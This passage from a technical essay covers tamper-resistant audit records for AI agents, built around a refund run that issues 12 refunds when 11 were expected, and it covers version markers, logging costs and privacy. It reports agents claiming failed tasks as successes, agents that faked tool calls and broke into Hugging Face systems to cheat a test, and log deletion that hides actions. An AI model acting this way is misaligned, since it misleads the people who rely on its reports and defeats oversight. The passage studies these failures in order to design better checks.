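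It also misses assumptions that depend on what happens while the code is running, which is largely why recall fell to 0.532 on calls from runs in which the agent had solved its task. Shan and colleagues evaluated it only on Python bug-fixing. In a live business, the data could also change between the check and the call.

### Does comparison only move the trust?

A person or program has to compare the statement with the delta, and could be just as wrong as the agent. The reviewer may therefore seem to have only replaced trust in the agent with trust in whoever or whatever does the comparison.

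Advani's results support this worry when a language model does the comparison. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had completed their customer-service tasks, and scored each model by how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of five prompts, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat confident closing words as a sign of success. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

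A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83, but it also relied on wording. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20 to 25% of cases.

These judges had to decide from an account of a task whether the whole task was complete. Comparing "11 new rows" with 12 rows is a much smaller job that a short program can do, and anyone who doubts the result can read the program, rerun it or count the rows by hand.

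When a comparison requires interpreting text, it helps to leave the model as little to decide as possible. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, a program determined which files had reached the agent, so the judging model only had to decide what the agent claimed about them in its report. The model did not see the rest of the run. It could still misread a report, but a person could catch the error by comparing the report with the list of files.

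The comparison depends on a record that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A harness that the agent can't write to makes such faking harder. So does taking the delta from the database itself, because the agent would then have to falsify two records consistently.

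Independent access to the data may also discourage false reports. In Advani's telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the account, and agents presented only 3% of their failures as successes, compared with 45% in the airline tasks. But this was the only setting where the customer could check, and Advani warns that other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

Someone who knows the shop still has to decide whether customer 212 was charged by mistake, but no longer has to judge the agent's whole account of its work.

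## How can the levels be joined in one record, and what does it cost?

A reviewer can compare the agent's stated purpose with the state delta only if something links the two. In the refund run, the statement is in the harness's log, the 12 new rows are in the shop's database, and the evidence of payment is with the card processor. A joined record links these levels with shared identifiers but keeps them separate so that readers can compare them.

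### One record for the refunds

| Written | Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Identifiers | Run 88, call 3; hash of the previous record | Harness |
| Before | Instruction | "Refund 40 dollars to each customer we charged twice in March" | Owner |
| Before | Stated purpose | "Refund 40 dollars to each customer with two payments for one order in March. Expected effects: 11 new rows in the refunds table, 11 emails, no other changes." | Model |
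| Before | Approval | Owner, 2 April, 10:14; valid for one run | Harness |
| Before | Tool call | refund_payments, version 4; March; same customer, equal amounts; 40 | Model; harness for the version |
| Before | Idempotency key | 88-3, to which the tool adds the customer's number | Harness |
| Before | Starting point | Position 7310 in the database's log | Database |
| After | Result | 12 refunds issued | Tool |
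| After | Delta | Refunds table: 12 new rows, all with the mark 88-3. No changes in other tables | Database |
| After | Payments | 12 refund numbers, with the customer and status of each | Card processor |
| After | Emails | 12 message numbers | Mail service |

Most of the links between levels rely on the identifier 88-3. The tool stores it in each new row and sends it to the card processor with each payment. If an employee issues a thirteenth refund by hand during the run, its row lacks the identifier. The shop can therefore tell that refund from the agent's 12, which it could not do by comparing two snapshots.

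A program can compare the expected 11 rows with the actual 12 and alert someone. To find the extra row, that person needs the orders table, which appears in neither the call nor the delta. The starting point takes only a few bytes, but it lets the shop rebuild the orders table as it stood before the run, if it has a backup and the log from that time. The rebuilt table would show two orders for customer 212, and the refund number would identify the payment to reverse.

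The approval field has a limit because an agent might otherwise reuse an approval after a crash or rollback. Shah and Kathrotia therefore count how often the agent has used each approval and store the count outside the conversation, where a rollback can't reset it.

Some records already join two levels. A tool record in *AgentRewind* contains an identifier, a hash of the input, the arguments, the returned value and any error, and the software can find the saved version of the files for that call. That would be enough for a coding task in one folder, but the record has no place for the card processor's refund numbers.

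### The order of writing

Under the write-ahead rule, the harness must store the first seven fields safely before it runs the tool. It adds the other four afterwards.

Old values are an exception, because nobody can read them after the change overwrites them. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) therefore records a file's content before each operation on it. In a database, one transaction can cover both the change and its delta, as in Guo and colleagues' proxy, so a crash leaves both or neither.

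If a record has a first half but no second half, the outcome is unknown. The refund tool may never have started, it may have stopped after seven payments, or it may have finished just before the harness crashed. The shop can use the identifiers in the first half to search the refunds table for rows with the mark 88-3 and ask the card processor about each idempotency key. Until it has done so, running the tool again could repeat actions already taken, which is why Balakrishnan and colleagues aim for each command to run at most once.

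The shop should put whatever it finds out in a new entry that refers to call 3. If someone filled in the empty fields instead, later readers would mistake a reconstruction for something the harness recorded at the time.

The second half may also have been written and then deleted. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, tested its log and found that a hash chain revealed every altered entry but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Someone could hide a refund by deleting the last entries, and the log would look as if the run had crashed. Regularly copying the latest hash to another organisation would expose most such deletions.

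In the opposite case, a change has no first half because it came from an employee, a scheduled job, or an agent that found a route the harness doesn't log.

### Version markers

In ARIES, the page LSN tells recovery whether a page already contains a change. Files, rows and web resources often have something similar:

- A row can have a version number that goes up with every update.
- A file has a hash, which changes when its content does.
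- A web server can send an entity tag, a short string that identifies the current version of a resource. A program that wants to change the resource sends the tag back, and the server refuses the change if the tag is out of date.

Suppose an agent edits the shop's returns policy, and the record notes that the edit took the page from version 17 to version 18. The current version then shows whether the delta still applies:

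| Current version | Meaning | To redo the edit | To undo the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | The edit is missing | Apply the delta | Nothing to do |
| 18 | The edit is there, and nobody has written since | Nothing to do | Restore the old text |
| 19 or higher | Somebody has written since | Compare the texts first | Compare the texts first |

A hash gives less information because it shows only whether the text is the same, not which version is newer. If an employee restores the old text, the hash returns to its earlier value, as though nobody had edited the page. The record must also hold the version that the agent's own write produced, preferably taken from the server's reply to that write. If the harness fetches the version a moment later, it may get one produced by somebody else's edit.

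Version markers can also reveal that a file changed between an agent's read and its write. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), several agents share one set of files, and each file has a version counter. When an agent writes to a file, it must name the version it expects. If the versions don't match, the agent gets the current text and a list of changes since it last read the file, so it can plan again without rereading everything.

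A marker covers only its own resource. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for agents that work on shared text, explains that entity tags weren't enough for its purposes because an agent may read one item and write to another, and the tag on the second doesn't show that the first has changed. A joined record should therefore also include the versions of whatever the agent relied on.

The version number used in the check must come from the harness, not the model. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* on 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models, then changed the data before each action ran. When the check used the version number the model repeated in its request, 4.9% of the actions led to an unsafe change, compared with none when it used the number the harness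 recorded as it served the data. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

The same experiments show that a version check is a crude test of whether an action is still right. Adding an audit note to a data set raises its version number, and so does recording that the data set failed validation, but only the second is a reason to stop. In tests with scripted actions on a PostgreSQL database, the version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. A check of the relevant facts, such as "validation passed", blocked none of them, but it missed all five hazards that its designers had deliberately left out of its conditions. The version check caught three of those. A changed version is therefore a reason to look again, and it helps if the record states the facts that the action depends on.

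### Which level suits which resource

| Resource | What the record should rely on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Database rows | The delta, with keys, old values and versions | The data that determined the command's effect may have changed |
| Text files | The delta, with a hash of the whole file before and after | People can read it, and old versions are cheap to keep |
| Cloud settings | The old and new values, with the provider's version marker | The call usually contains only the new value |
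| Payments and messages | The call, its idempotency key and the provider's reference number | The provider holds the changed data |
| Reads | The call, with a version or hash of what came back | There is no delta |
| Arbitrary scripts | The script's text and the net change to the files | The call reveals little |

How much of a database row a program needs to log depends on the change it may have to undo. To undo an insertion, it needs only the new row's key. To undo an update, it needs the old values of the changed columns, and to undo a deletion, the whole row. In MariaDB, a database descended from MySQL, the *binlog_row_image* setting controls how much is logged. By default, the log holds every column before and after a change. The NOBLOB option leaves out large values where it can, for example when they didn't change. The MINIMAL option saves space by logging only the key and the new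 values of the changed columns. If account 17's balance changed from 1,000 to 900, the log would have the 900 but not the 1,000, so a program couldn't use it to undo the update. It couldn't use the log to restore a deleted row either.

An exception is a deterministic bulk change, such as paying interest on a million accounts. In that case, as in adaptive logging, the log can record the command instead of the changed rows if the organization has a copy of the starting data.

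**Text files.** The operation log of the coding agent mentioned above holds a file's old content only for changes made with the agent's own file tools, and it keeps at most 50 operations in memory. The agent therefore also takes a Git snapshot at every step that modifies files, in a repository separate from the user's own. To undo a step, it compares the current files with the snapshot and restores those that differ.

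**Cloud settings.** The call may be "set the timeout to 60 seconds", which is enough to repeat the change but not to reverse it. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoUndo* that undo needs a record of whether the setting existed before and, if so, its old value, because a setting that didn't exist has to be deleted. For an ordered list, such as a chain of filters on incoming requests, undo also needs the order.

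Researchers examined 197 changes that a model had proposed to an agent's own harness, all of which improved the harness but couldn't be reliably undone. When undo could save and restore only simple state, such as configuration values and prompts, a program with full knowledge of the harness could reverse 48 of them. When undo could also handle ordered lists, files and network connections, the program could reverse 191. So whether an agent's change is reversible depends partly on what people chose to record.

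For payments and messages, the shop's delta is only the shop's own account of what happened. With the refund number, the shop can ask the card processor whether a customer has the money, and it usually needs that number to dispute or reverse the payment. For an email, the record should also include the text as the mail service sent it, because the template may change later.

For each read, a version marker is enough if one exists and the provider keeps old versions. Otherwise the record needs the content itself, or at least a hash that can confirm what the agent saw if a copy turns up.

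**Arbitrary scripts.** The harness can measure what a script did, even though it can't predict it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that by default takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent the net change. It also keeps the changes that a rollback undoes, because they are evidence of what went wrong. Some other file systems delete them. The snapshots cover only files, so to learn what a script sent over the network, the harness has to run the script where it can also log connections.

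### Springdrift's use of Git

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that runs continuously and records changes to its own state in Git. One directory holds the agent's configuration, memory and logs. Every five minutes by default, a background process commits the whole directory to Git as a new version. An operator can compare any two versions to see which facts the agent added to its memory, or restore an earlier one.

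Each delta therefore covers an interval rather than a single action. If the agent handles three emails in five minutes, Git shows their combined effect. Springdrift separates them with another log, which records every model call, tool call and safety decision within a numbered cycle of work. An operator can trace each remembered fact to the cycle that created it. In Brady's example, the logs were enough to reconstruct a 56-second cycle with six model calls and five tool calls, without access to the running agent.

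The design has a weakness that Brady doesn't discuss. The logs are in the same directory as the rest of the state, so restoring Monday's version also restores Monday's logs. The agent would then have no current record of an email it sent on Tuesday, though the recipient would still have it and Git would still have the later version. Shah and Kathrotia avoid this by keeping the audit log and the approvals in a separate store that the agent can't modify.

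Brady ran Springdrift for 23 days with one agent and one operator, and it was active on 19 of them. The logs grew to 41.3 megabytes, or about 2.2 megabytes per active day, and recorded 3,797 tool calls. The storage only grows, and Brady hasn't tested what happens over a longer period.

### What it costs in time

Like Shah and Kathrotia, and Bindschaedler and colleagues, several other projects have measured how long it takes to make records or run the checks that go with them. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts its checks in the kernel, the core of an operating system. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) timed a test version and a real product. *Proof of Execution* (2026) is a prototype that approves each action and seals a record of it.

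| Work | Typical time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an entry to a hash chain (*Governed MCP*) | 0.73 µs | In memory |
| Recording and checking one transfer of information (Shah and Kathrotia) | 12.5 to 81.6 µs | Medians for eight kinds of transfer, over 20,000 calls |
| Recording one tool call with full integrity protection (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | About 48 µs | The slowest 1% took about 30 ms or more, when the recorder signed a batch |
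| Writing an audit entry (*Persona-Execution Separation*) | 39 to 56 µs | In memory |
| Writing an audit entry (*Persona-Execution Separation*) | 6.34 ms | To a database in the real product; 20 writes |
| All checks on a request with one tool call (*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*) | 174 µs | One laptop; mostly spent on verifying signatures |
| Approving an action and sealing its record (*Proof of Execution*) | 2.7 ms | Prototype with a fairly simple policy |
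| Checking a call before it runs (Nian and colleagues) | 8.3 ms | 1,000 calls, including a network round trip and a policy check |

The microsecond figures cover only building and protecting a record. Saving it where it will survive a crash takes much longer. *Governed MCP* puts a persistent write at about a millisecond, more than a thousand times as long as adding the entry in memory, and its design doesn't wait for that write at every decision. With a joined record, the system has to save at least the first half before it sends the refunds, or a crash could leave no trace of them.

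If each durable write takes 1 to 6 milliseconds, writing the two halves of the refund record would take 2 to 12 milliseconds. Adding a check like the one Nian and colleagues report would bring the total to roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds. They put a typical model call at 1 to 30 seconds, so nobody would notice the delay in the refund run. It would matter more for a fast tool that an agent calls thousands of times. *Proof of Execution* added 65.9% to the time of a minimal single action, but only 4.4% when 50 actions ran in parallel.

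### What it costs in storage

Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes. Compaction took the longest because it compares the text before and after. At about 512 bytes per record, a thousand transfers need half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte daily. In LogAct, by Balakrishnan and colleagues, a 30-second task to write, compile and run a small program produced about 80 kilobytes of log. About 70 kilobytes were the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every request. LogAct logs only additions to the conversation, whereas logging each request in full would store those 70 kilobytes again for every model call.

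None of these figures include the old and new values of the data that the agent changed. Shah and Kathrotia's records contain hashes and pointers, and LogAct's contain the agent's conversation. Capturing the values costs extra, and the amount depends on the data:

- In a database, saving the old rows and the affected keys raised the time for each request to 1.3 times what it had been, in the 50 tasks that Guo and colleagues replayed. This added less than 0.3% to the total time, because most of it went on the model.
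- In PostgreSQL's own log, recording the old values of every column roughly doubles the size of each update's record, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The increase can be much larger for tables with long texts or images, because the database also logs the ones that didn't change.
- For files and running programs, Guo and colleagues' incremental snapshots after each tool call added 1% to the time of system administration tasks and less than 3% to software build tasks. Full copies added 20% and 59%.

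The size of a delta depends on how much the agent changed, so an average isn't much use for planning. Twelve new refunds might take a kilobyte or two, but one command that reformats a large table could produce gigabytes.

### Too much to read, too sensitive to keep

The refund record has 11 fields for a single call, and an agent can make hundreds of calls in an afternoon, so nobody would read it all. Most readers don't need to, because a program can compare the expected effects with the delta and show people the calls where they differ. For the refund run, it would show one line, "expected 11 rows, found 12", and the reviewer could open the rest from there.

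The record can also be much smaller than the evidence it refers to. Shah and Kathrotia keep full texts in a separate store and put only a pointer to each text in the record, with a hash that shows whether anyone has altered it. The record can also leave out anything that a program can work out again. If Git has both versions of a file, the record needs their identifiers but not the list of changed lines. The model's output, the card processor's reply, an overwritten value and the time of an approval can't be worked out again, so they belong in full in the record or its store. Once somebody clears out the store, the pointers are useless and the hashes can't restore anything. If the shop wants to be able to undo a change for 90 days, it has to keep the old values that long.

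Sensitive data is a harder problem, because old values are often what a customer wanted to remove. If an agent deletes a home address at the customer's request, a log that supports undo still contains the address.

Replacing the data with hashes gives only limited protection, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and see which result matches the one in the log. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, which nobody can test this way without the secret key. They put any full text that a reviewer will need in a store that is encrypted or has restricted access. The shop can then delete an address from the store without breaking the hash chain, as long as the chain covers only the hash of the address. After the deletion, the shop can't undo the change or show the old value.

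Images don't fit this scheme well. A screenshot of a changing web page can't be fetched again, so the record must keep the image itself, not just a hash, and a thousand full screenshots take hundreds of megabytes or more. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only part of the image, or only what changed since the last one, and blacking out personal details first. Each method requires deciding what to leave out before anyone knows what a reviewer will ask.
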